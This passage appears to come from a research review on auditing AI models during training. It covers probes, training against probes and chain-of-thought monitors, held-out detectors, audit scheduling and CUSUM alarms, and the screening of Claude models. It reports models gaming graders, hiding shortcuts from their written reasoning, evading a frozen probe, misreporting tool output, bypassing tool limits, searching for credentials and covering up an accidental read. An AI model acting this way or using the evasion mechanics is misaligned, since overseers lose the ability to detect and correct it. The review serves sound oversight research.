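Patching still helped, since 10% of models would have been misaligned without any audit. But someone who knew the audit's error rates and didn't know about the patching would estimate the risk at 2.3%. Patching would do as well as discarding only if it fixed about 96% of the misaligned models it was applied to. If it fixed none, the misaligned share would return to 10%.

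*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) explains why discarding models that fail an audit keeps its value. If a developer reruns the same training process until a model passes, that model is as likely to be aligned as any other that passes. This requires the runs to be independent, though. If the fault is in the training data, every rerun will have it too, and a developer who keeps rerunning until the audit happens to miss the fault ends up back at 10%.

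Developers also can't lightly discard a frontier model after months of training, particularly when 45 of every 125 flags are false alarms. They are more likely to return to an earlier checkpoint, change the data and resume training, which is the case where the number of superficial fixes matters. The 50% in the example is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure.

### Training a model against a probe

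In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen tested the strongest use of an audit result by making probe scores the only signal for improving a model's behaviour. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

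At each step, the model wrote answers and the probe scored the activation at every token, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest. For a single probe with score z, each token added

max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss. A token that scored 0.5 added 1.5, and a token at −1 or below added nothing. A second term penalised the model for changing its answers to ordinary requests.

The group compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe stayed unchanged during training. A continuously updated probe was trained a little further after each change to the model, on the new activations for the same labelled examples. A retrained probe started from scratch each time. After training, the group fitted a fresh probe to see whether harmfulness was still readable. Before training, the AUC was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama.

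| Probe used in training | Harmful behaviour | Rotation of the linear probe | AUC of a fresh probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Remained common | None | 0.85–0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Fell substantially | Up to about 90° | 0.85–0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | Fell by a similar amount | Up to about 90° | 0.84–0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together across the probe's fixed boundary and remained separable from each other. An auditor relying on that probe would have seen the flags disappear and might have concluded that training had worked. The movement was mostly a translation, as in some cases of ordinary drift, so resetting the threshold on harmless examples would probably have exposed the problem.

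When Qwen was trained against updated probes, its honesty score on questions that pressured it to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with a set of them. But the probe directions rotated by up to 90°, so an auditor would need to refit any old probe after this kind of training.

The fresh probes are somewhat encouraging for later audits. They scored about as well as before on several other datasets too, which shows that a trained model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. But the tests used mainly text prepared in advance, much of it written by other models or by the model before training, so a probe might still miss the trained model's own remaining bad answers. On the questions that pressured Qwen to lie, a fresh probe had an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so monitoring was already weak on the test where honesty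 improved.

The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They also often satisfied the probe by producing garbled text or reinterpreting the request. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish, meaning an exceptionally tasty one. On a similar harmless recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper presents this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the result also suggests that the probe partly responds to vocabulary.

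### The penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, and there is stronger evidence that training can make that reasoning less informative. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI added a monitor of the model's chain of thought (CoT) to the training reward. A small amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved models. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, however, further training taught the model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning while it continued to cheat.

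Google later found a similar effect in a small training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage with the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

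If the signs in the solutions are a fair count, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop may therefore have come from the model using fewer words to discuss shortcuts. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

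In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to this pressure, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in discussion, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which reinforcement learning often produces anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

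### Why reasoning text and activations may respond differently

A model penalized for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning can often stop mentioning it and still take it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) points out that the written steps need not include what led to the answer, so the penalty can make some sentences less likely without changing the model's method. Leaving out the shortcut is harder when the task is so difficult that the model has to work it out in writing, so a penalty may hide easy shortcuts first.

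A model's activations are part of the computation that produces its answer. If later layers use the information that a solution is a shortcut, erasing that information could make the model worse at taking the shortcut. Training would then be more likely to keep the information and, perhaps, to keep it readable.

But this protects only information that the model uses, and a probe may read something else. It also doesn't keep that information in the direction the probe reads. In the frozen-probe result, the model evaded the probe even though its behaviour and the underlying distinction both stayed intact.

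The two experiments also applied pressure differently. Google's penalty scored text that the model had already written, while the probe study calculated how each activation should change. So the results can't show that activations are generally more robust than text. To compare them, researchers could apply the same amount of reward pressure to each, then test a reasoning monitor and a fresh probe on the shortcuts that remain.

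### Whether to use interpretability in training

Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on its reasoning or internals, because people need those to discover misbehaviour and training on them teaches the model to defeat the tools that inspect them. MacDermott also considers training against a misalignment detector "doomed", but thinks using one to decide which models to keep is a good idea.

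*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, questions the clean division between training and testing signals. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect indicators of alignment. The reply argues that some are better used in training and others held back, and that the choice affects how well developers can measure alignment later. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that training against such indicators can produce the desired behaviour, and that current models are fairly well aligned in some important ways.

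An audit also does little good if nobody can fix what it finds. Redwood Research notes in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that researchers can use a detector to study ways to remove misalignment, by iterating or even training against the detector, and that this works better when the detector is more robust. Training on a model's outputs can reward the model for merely looking aligned.

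The probe study provides some evidence for this side. A standard method for removing refusals raised an ordinary Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. The same method changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens under stronger optimisation. Training against one frozen probe may make only that probe unreliable. Refitting the probe after every step could be worse for auditors, because training then pushes against each new direction in which the property becomes readable, and might eventually leave none. That mostly didn't happen in the probe study, but some later layers became harder to read when the probe was retrained from scratch. The runs lasted 30 to 50 steps and changed only small added sets of weights. The study leaves open whether the result would hold under stronger optimisation,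 which is a good reason not to rely on it for a frontier run.

The harm from making a probe unreliable by training against it also depends on what the probe detects. Auditors would lose little if it detected an ugly coding habit but much more if it detected deception, so the case for keeping tools out of training is strongest for deception.

### Keeping a detector in reserve

A held-out detector is one whose results have not influenced the model. It helps only if it catches the cases the first detector misses.

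In the worked example, patching left 60 misaligned models among 1,000. Suppose a held-out detector also catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, 12 misaligned and 893 aligned models pass, so 1.3% of the passing models are misaligned. If the patches hid the problem from both detectors, all 60 misaligned models pass, and the share is 6.3%. A second linear probe fitted on the same examples could easily miss most of the same models. A sparse autoencoder, a behavioural test or a probe built from different examples is more likely to make different errors.

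Researchers could measure this overlap before relying on it. They would train a model against one detector, check how much the bad behaviour fell, and then test how well several detectors not used in training find what remains. The fresh probes in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study test this only partially, because they are the same kind of tool as the probes used in training.

A held-out detector also becomes less reliable with reuse. If it flags a model and the developer changes the data, then tests the new model with the same detector, the detector has started to influence training. One precaution is to keep another detector for the release decision and set its threshold before the run. If the model fails that test and the developer patches it, the developer needs to use a new detector for the next decision or be much more sceptical of the old one's results.

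### Separate audit teams and intervention logs

A separate audit team can keep the detector, its examples and its scores from the people who choose the training data, so that they can't tune the data to the test, even unintentionally. But a bare "fail" gives them little information about what to fix, and repeated attempts to pass still create selection pressure.

Auditors can reduce this conflict by reporting causes that people can verify without the detector, rather than giving instructions such as "reduce the deception score". For example, an autoencoder helped to find the translated prompts behind Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language replies, but anyone could confirm the fault by reading the data, and the repair didn't need to aim at a better autoencoder result.

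Separation also can't undo past interventions on a model, so auditors need a log of them. In the worked example, 40 of the 125 patched models (32%) are misaligned, compared with 2.3% of the models that passed the first time. Both groups pass the same audit. The log lets an auditor be much more suspicious of the patched models, instead of assigning every model the same 6% chance of being misaligned.

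A useful audit record would include the checkpoint, the detector and its threshold, the result, who saw it, what they changed and how they decided the change had worked. It should also include failed attempts, since a model that passed on its fifth patch deserves less trust than one that passed on its first. Apollo's proposed process reviews would give outside assessors this kind of record.

Developers can't calculate the total pressure from the log, because there is no accepted way to add up the pressure from a discarded run, a changed grader and a new batch of examples. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This could help measure the pressure within a run, but developers would still need to keep a written record of their own decisions between runs.

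Developers should keep samples of the model's reasoning and solutions alongside the log. Google was able to measure the effect of its penalty by analysing an existing training run only because it still had material from early and late in training to compare.

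## Choosing how often to audit

Each audit takes staff time and compute, and acting on its results can make later audits less informative. The best frequency therefore depends on how long a problem stays visible and how much harm it does before someone finds it. Engineers face the same question with safety valves and early-warning systems, which can fail without anyone noticing, and much of their mathematics applies here. The prices, fault rates and detection rates in the worked examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a frontier training run.

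### Signs that disappear

Suppose a sign of trouble is visible for w steps and audits happen every D steps, at times unrelated to when the sign appears. The chance that an audit falls within the window is

min(1, w/D)

If a sign is visible for 400 steps and audits are 2,000 steps apart, the chance that an audit happens while the sign is visible is 20%. If each audit detects a visible sign 80% of the time, the overall chance of catching it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

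With audits every 250 steps, the window always contains at least one audit and has a 60% chance of containing two, because 400/250 = 1.6. If the two audits' errors are independent, the chance of catching the sign is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 90%

Most of that improvement comes from shortening the interval to 400 steps, which gives 80%. Beyond that, more frequent audits help only by giving the auditor a second chance, which may be worth little. Two audits 250 steps apart would probably use the same probe and examples on nearly the same model, so whatever made the first miss the sign could easily make the second miss it too. Using a different tool for the second audit might help more than running it sooner.

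An auditor who wants to act before the sign disappears also has to allow for the time an audit takes. If an audit takes 150 training steps to produce a result, only audits started in the first 250 steps of the window finish in time. With audits every 2,000 steps, the chance of a timely detection falls from 16% to 10%.

The hardest quantity to estimate is w. If the sign is meant as an early warning, w could be zero, because internal signals often change no earlier than behaviour.

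### Faults that last

An auditor can find a lasting fault at any later audit, so what matters is how long it goes unnoticed. Let c be the cost of an audit, r the chance per step that a fault begins, and h the loss for each step of training with an undetected fault. If audits always work, a fault begins on average halfway between two of them and goes unnoticed for D/2 steps. The expected cost per training step is therefore

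c/D + rhD/2

The first term falls as audits become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where −c/D² + rh/2 = 0, which gives

D = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose an audit costs $2,000, a fault begins about once in 100,000 steps, and each undetected step wastes $100 of compute. Then D = √(2 × 2,000 / (0.00001 × 100)) = 2,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps, the developer would pay $100,000 for 50 audits and expect to lose another $100,000 to undetected faults.

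Doubling or halving the interval would raise that total by only 25%, from $200,000 to $250,000. r is mostly a guess, but if it is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by only a factor of two, which adds the same 25%.

The square-root rule comes from classical inspection theory. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, credits it to Barlow and Hunter, who published it in 1960 as an approximation for rare faults. Their exact equation gives 1,993 steps in this example.

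Even spacing is best only when the fault rate is constant. In "Optimum Checking Procedures" (1963), Barlow, Hunter and Proschan showed that the intervals between checks should shrink over time for a broad class of systems that become more likely to fail with age. Keller's "Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure" gives a simpler rule, that the frequency of checks should be proportional to the square root of the fault rate. If a fault is four times as likely per step during reinforcement learning as during pretraining, and all else is equal, audits should be twice as frequent during reinforcement learning.

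Munford lists the theory's assumptions, and model audits break several of them. One is that an inspection always reveals the true state. If an audit detects a fault with probability q, independently each time, the fault goes unnoticed for an average of D(1/q − 1/2) steps. At q = 0.8, the best interval falls from 2,000 steps to about 1,630. Another assumption is that inspection does no harm. If repeated audits make a detector less reliable because developers keep acting on its results, each audit does some harm, which is a reason for longer intervals.

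Munford adds a cost model that fits training well. When an inspector finds a machine out of adjustment, the factory may not know when the problem began, so it scraps everything made since the last good inspection. Similarly, a developer who returns to the last checkpoint that passed loses the whole interval, not half of it. The best spacing is then √(c/(rh)), or about 1,410 steps in the example.

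The formula works best for faults whose harm grows steadily, such as a broken grader that wastes compute. If a fault does no harm until release but becomes harder to detect as training continues, the auditor should instead estimate how long it stays detectable and use the calculation for temporary signs.

### How false alarms accumulate

If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is

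1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Checking every 250 steps in a 100,000-step run means 400 checks. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the run produces four false alarms on average, with a 98% chance of at least one. Running several probes at each check increases the number further.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 100 checks at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per check. The auditor would need thousands of benign examples to set that threshold reliably, and the probe might then detect very little. In the *AgentDecept* tests, tightening the false-alarm rate per turn from 5% to 1% cut the number of deceptive runs caught from 37 to 7.

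Checks on neighbouring checkpoints usually aren't independent, so false alarms tend to cluster. This makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than the 63% expected from independent checks. However, a probe whose scores have drifted upward may raise the same false alarm at every check until someone resets its threshold.

### Adding up evidence across checks

A threshold applied to one check at a time ignores everything the earlier checks found. Five slightly high scores in a row can be better evidence of a change than one very high score, and cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detection uses this. After each check, it updates a running total:

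Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

Here zₙ is how many standard deviations the latest score is above its normal average, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift that the auditor wants to detect. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold b. Normal scores average less than k, so S keeps falling back to zero, but a lasting upward shift makes S grow.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which the average rises slightly after the tenth sample. No later sample is more than 2.9 standard deviations above normal, so a conventional limit of three would miss the change. The CUSUM uses k = 0.25 and b = 5.6. Its total is 1.57 at the tenth sample, then rises to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, which exceeds b and triggers the alarm at the thirteenth. This is unusually quick, since the formula in the same course notes gives an average delay of about 22 samples for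 a shift this size.

The total also gives a rough estimate of when the change began. It was last at zero at the seventh sample, so the estimated start is the eighth, three samples before the change actually began. An auditor could use an estimate like this to decide which saved checkpoints to examine first.

CUSUM can reduce false alarms without slowing detection. If scores are independent and normally distributed, a 1% threshold takes about 11 checks on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and b = 4.39 takes about nine and raises a false alarm once in 500 checks instead of once in 100. Over 100 checks, the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to about 18%. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a software company's teaching page, reports a larger difference in speed, with a standard chart taking 44 samples on average to detect a shift of the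 same size and CUSUM taking 10.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) offers some measured evidence from language models. It looks for the point in a reply where a model begins making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a learned version of CUSUM flagged the onset after 11 to 13 tokens, while a linear detector that judged each token separately took 31. These delays count only the onsets that the CUSUM caught, and they come from single replies, not successive checkpoints.

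*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied change detection to training checkpoints to find the point where a model began to favour grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. But it analysed the checkpoints after the fact and trimmed both ends of the series, so it couldn't have detected a change at the newest checkpoint, which a live alarm has to do.

CUSUM is harder to use during training because successive checkpoints have similar weights. Their scores tend to be high or low together, so CUSUM's running total can climb without any real change. In one case from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 checks to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

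The other problem is deciding what counts as normal, since training is supposed to change the model. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) discusses e-detectors, newer methods that guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm even when the baseline distribution isn't fully known. With the alarm level set at 500, a false alarm takes at least 500 checks on average. But the auditor still has to define which changes are acceptable. One option is to monitor the difference between the current run and an earlier run with the same recipe, compared at the same steps.

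CUSUM also needs several checks to build up evidence, so it may miss a sign that appears in only one or two checks. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run it together with an ordinary threshold, which is better at detecting large, sudden changes.

### Events that can trigger an audit

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes using such alarms on deployed models to start an audit, bring in human reviewers or suspend a feature. Developers can do the same during training, when they already record many measurements.

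Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives a schedule for such measurements:

| Measurement | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Usable share of the data in an update | Every update | Training on answers from an outdated copy of the model |
| Divergence from the base model on neutral text | Every 25–50 steps | A general change in behaviour |
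| Movement of the activations | Every checkpoint | Where and in which direction the internals are changing |
| How evenly a model divides work among its expert subnetworks | Every checkpoint | A few experts taking over |
| Attention patterns | Selected checkpoints | What the model attends to at important decisions |
| Predictions at each layer, and changes in the weights | Offline | Where a prediction forms and how far training moved the weights |

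Running these measurements added about 9% overhead to a full experiment. Verma worked with one or a few GPUs, so the figure may not apply to a frontier run. The overhead also depends heavily on how often the measurements run. In *Second-Order, First-Class* (2026), a diagnostic for an optimiser slowed training by 12% when it ran every ten steps and by 54% when it ran at every step. Steps in that test took about a millisecond, and the diagnostic would take up a different share of a large model's much longer steps.

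To measure divergence from the base model, the developer gives both models the same neutral prompts and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. In its usual form, the divergence is

Σ p_base · ln(p_base / p_new)

summed over the possible tokens. If the base model gives two tokens 50% each and the new model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.22. It would be the same if the new model preferred the other token, so the number shows how much the model changed, but not whether the change is bad. Verma warns against treating it as a measure of quality and recommends comparing runs only at the same step.

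A trigger based on activation similarity could fail to prompt an audit when one is most needed. *PRISM* (2026) measured how much activations changed during mid-training, a stage of further training before reinforcement learning, and during reinforcement learning itself. Mid-training changed the activations considerably, but their similarity before and after reinforcement learning stayed close to 1 at every layer, even though the models got better at their tasks. An auditor who waited for a drop in similarity might therefore never audit reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to exploit graders.

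Measured movement isn't always a problem either. In one of Verma's runs, the activations moved away from the base model until step 100 and had reversed direction by step 125, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better configuration. An audit trigger based on the direction of movement would have flagged the reversal.

A jump in reward is a more direct warning of reward hacking, but it can also mean that the model has learned the task, so the auditor should compare reward with a separate measure of accuracy. Verma describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The guide lists building an automatic alarm for this pattern as an unsolved problem. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test on the gap between reward and held-out accuracy would be a simple place to start.

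A trigger should normally start an audit instead of stopping the run. Verma describes a run that an entropy rule (a limit on how random the model's choices were) stopped at around step 50, when held-out accuracy was 0.586. After Verma resumed the run, accuracy reached 0.645 at step 60 and 0.653 at step 70, so leaving it stopped would have meant missing a useful improvement.

Developers know when they introduce new data, a new grader or a new set of tasks, so they can schedule an audit immediately, without measuring anything first. The first checks should come soon after the change. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning runs on insecure code, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, so the first check on a 250-step schedule would have come too late. One reasonable schedule is to check 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps after the change and then return to the usual interval. New fine-tuning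 is also a reason to recheck the probes themselves, which Duan recommends doing by default.

### Saving checkpoints for a later search

Saving a checkpoint usually takes much less work than auditing it, and it lets the auditor decide later whether to audit it. For example, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) describes the 154 public checkpoints of the Pythia models. Eleven are close together at the start of training, when models change fastest, and the other 143 come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

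If an auditor finds a lasting fault at the end of a run, they can locate where it began by bisection, testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. Ten tests are enough to find the first faulty checkpoint among 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

This assumes the tests are reliable. Suppose each test misses a faulty checkpoint 20% of the time and never flags a clean one. About half of the tested checkpoints will be faulty, and a single miss sends the search into the wrong half, so the chance of finding the true onset is only about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Requiring three independent clean results before accepting a checkpoint as clean raises this to about 96%, but can take up to 30 tests. A fault is easier to find once the auditor knows what it looks like, so the miss rate may be lower in this search than in the original audit.

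Bisection can miss a temporary change. If a representation appears at checkpoint 300 and is gone by checkpoint 340, neither the first nor the last checkpoint contains it, so the auditor has no reason to start searching. An auditor who suspected something anyway would test checkpoint 512, find nothing, and not know which half to search next. To find a change that lasts for at least 16 checkpoints, the auditor has to test every sixteenth one, or 64 out of 1,024. No later search can find a change that appeared and disappeared between two saved checkpoints.

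Storage limits how many checkpoints a developer can keep. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,024 copies would need around 205 terabytes. Resuming training also requires the optimiser's state, which can be several times as large as the weights. A developer could save both at widely spaced checkpoints and only the weights in between, since an auditor can run a probe with the weights alone.

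*Scheduling Checks and Saves* studies a related problem, a long computing job on a machine that can fail without anyone noticing. The operator can save the work after each check that finds no fault, so that a failure means repeating only the work since the last save. Developers should similarly record which checkpoints passed an audit and keep the full state of the latest one that did. They should also keep unaudited checkpoints, because an auditor would search those to find when a fault began.

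### Combining cheap checks with deep audits

Frequent automated checks can cost very little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested whether companies had changed the models behind 189 online services by requesting the probabilities of a single token every hour for more than four months. The method cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two others, and detected changes slightly better than the $332 one (AUC 0.915 against 0.878). A check for any change at all would be useless during training, because the model changes at every step.

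Developers can use a check that takes little compute to decide when to run one that takes more. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does this for AI agents while they work, running CUSUM alarms throughout and using a second language model as a judge only when needed. Bayazit and colleagues took a similar approach to training checkpoints, measuring accuracy and activation similarity across many of them and training crosscoders on only a few.

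The next table compares schedules for a run of 100,000 steps. All its numbers are illustrative. A deep audit costs $2,000, detects a visible problem 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A cheap check costs $5, detects the problem 30% of the time and has a 1% false-alarm rate. In the last two rows, the cheap check runs every 100 steps and each flag triggers a deep audit. All errors are independent.

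| Schedule | Chance of catching a 400-step sign | The same, if the cheap check can't detect it | Average delay in finding a lasting fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audit at the end only | 0.3% | 0.3% | 50,000 steps | $2,000 |
| Deep audit every 10,000 steps | 3% | 3% | 7,500 steps | $20,000 |
| Deep audit every 2,000 steps | 16% | 16% | 1,500 steps | $100,000 |
| Deep audit every 250 steps | 90% | 90% | 190 steps | $800,000 |
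| Cheap checks, deep audit when flagged | 67% | 3% | 370 steps | $25,000 |
| Cheap checks, plus a deep audit every 10,000 steps | 68% | 6% | 360 steps | $45,000 |

The last schedule costs $45,000: $5,000 for 1,000 cheap checks, $20,000 for deep audits after ten false alarms and $20,000 for the ten scheduled audits. Each cheap check made while the sign is present has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance of leading to its discovery, and four such checks fit into 400 steps. Spending the same $45,000 on evenly spaced deep audits would catch the sign only about 7% of the time.

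This advantage depends almost entirely on whether the lightweight check responds to the problem. A probe for harmful requests, for example, might never react to a model that deceives its grader. A deep audit would then catch the sign only if the schedule or a false alarm started one at the right time. Scheduled audits raise the chance of catching the sign by only one percentage point when the lightweight check works, but they double it from about 3% to about 6% when the check doesn't. Scheduled audits should therefore use different tools from the lightweight check and examine checkpoints that it did not flag. Developers could run them at fixed milestones, such as the ends of training stages or the compute thresholds in some company policies.

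The scheduled audits also test whether the lightweight check misses problems, but ten clean results are only weak evidence that it doesn't. If 26% of the unflagged checkpoints had a problem, ten randomly chosen ones would still all pass about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), even if deep audits never made mistakes. An auditor could learn more by deliberately training a small copy of the model to have the fault and measuring how often the lightweight check flags it, although a fault that arises naturally may look different.

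## What developers do now and what policies and laws require

Developers check models during training in three main ways, and their reports often present the results together. In behavioural tests, developers give the model a task and observe what it does. In transcript reading, people or other models read what it wrote. In interpretability, developers examine the model's internal activations. The first two methods let a company monitor a training run closely without looking inside the model, and they account for much of the monitoring that developers have documented.

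### SAE screening of Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it used an SAE to screen transcripts during post-training, the first time it had done this on such a scale. The researchers trained the SAE on one checkpoint, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline picked out features for concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The researchers added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

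They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, recorded each feature's highest activation, and flagged any transcript where a feature's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where a feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

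The sorting matters because each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts by design, and these false alarms add up across features.

Anthropic published three of the episodes it found. In one, the model searched the file system for grading criteria and eventually found them, while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, it bypassed the limits of its web browser tools by opening an application finder and running shell commands there. A good transcript monitor could probably have caught both, since the model's commands were in the text.

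The third episode is a better argument for reading activations. The task involved deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. As it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, so a grader that looked only at the result would have had no reason to reject it. The researchers worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral. However, the label is an interpretation of the texts that activate the feature, so it doesn't establish that the model judged the action wrong.

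Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the screening revealed, but it never used the feature activations as a training signal. Its description of the method omits how often it sampled, how many transcripts it covered, and how many known problems the screening would miss. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate how likely the screening is to catch a short-lived sign of a problem.

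Other experiments in the system card make a flag harder to interpret. In one transcript, the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Weakening an "unsafe and risky code" feature made it attempt the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour before refusals took over. High activation can therefore accompany either a bad action or a refusal. The causal effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, so a threshold set at one checkpoint may mean something different at the next.

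The researchers also compared the pretrained model with the final one, after post-training. They cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had each model continue them. From the pretrained model to the final one, cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted increased most, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly. The comparison doesn't show when in post-training these changes happened, and the pretrained model may have misbehaved partly because the transcripts already hinted at misbehaviour. The researchers struggled to trace the changes to particular representations, and searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better.

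### Interpretability in audits before release

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural-language autoencoders instead helped to explain problems that people had already noticed, such as the replies in the wrong language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a second case from this audit, in which behavioural tests first showed the model ignoring the output of its tools.

In one example, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the output, so the team concluded that it had registered the discrepancy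 but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported the conclusion that the model had relied on its own earlier result.

In one training transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro after its developers had told it not to, and added a variable indicating that it hadn't used one. Descriptions of the model's activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's text never mentioned. A reader could have spotted the false statement from the transcript alone, but would have had to guess the reason for it.

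Activations also helped distinguish an accident from the cover-up that followed. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer they contained. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model widened its confidence interval to make the answer look less exact. Anthropic found this kind of cover-up in a few transcripts from early versions and hasn't observed it in the final model.

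Much of the interpretability work in that system card used early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the results may not fully represent the final version. The work is therefore only indirect evidence about the finished model.

Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use Mythos Preview as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card, a team that included interpretability researchers ran about 12 assessments in parallel. The team found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic explains in its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview that these emerged when employees used the model for complex work. The company then changed the training in response, so this pilot use became another milestone for checking the model, though one based on behaviour.

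Anthropic also applies interpretability to whole sets of audit transcripts, to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic excluded transcripts whose set-up openly mentioned testing or monitoring. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the remaining turns, usually without the model saying so, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. The audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used a different method. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness affected a concrete choice,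 but cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the affected choices became better or worse.

These figures compare releases, so they can't show when in training evaluation awareness grew. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card has separate sections on reward hacking during training, pilot use and white-box tests, which use a model's internals. The published percentages for evaluation awareness come from the white-box section.

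### Reading transcripts during reinforcement learning

Anthropic has published more about how well its transcript monitoring works during training. For Mythos Preview, it first examined the training tasks for ways to cheat, then monitored the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. To test the monitoring, Anthropic ran a key part of it on realistic reward hacks and on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. This part detected all of the datasets and about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have treated each as a severe problem.

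The 90% refers to kinds of hack, so the monitor wouldn't necessarily flag 90% of all attempts. One hack it missed was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. A probe for knowing falsehoods might help there, if the model knew the answer was wrong. The monitor also struggled with models that did only the part of a task that would be graded.

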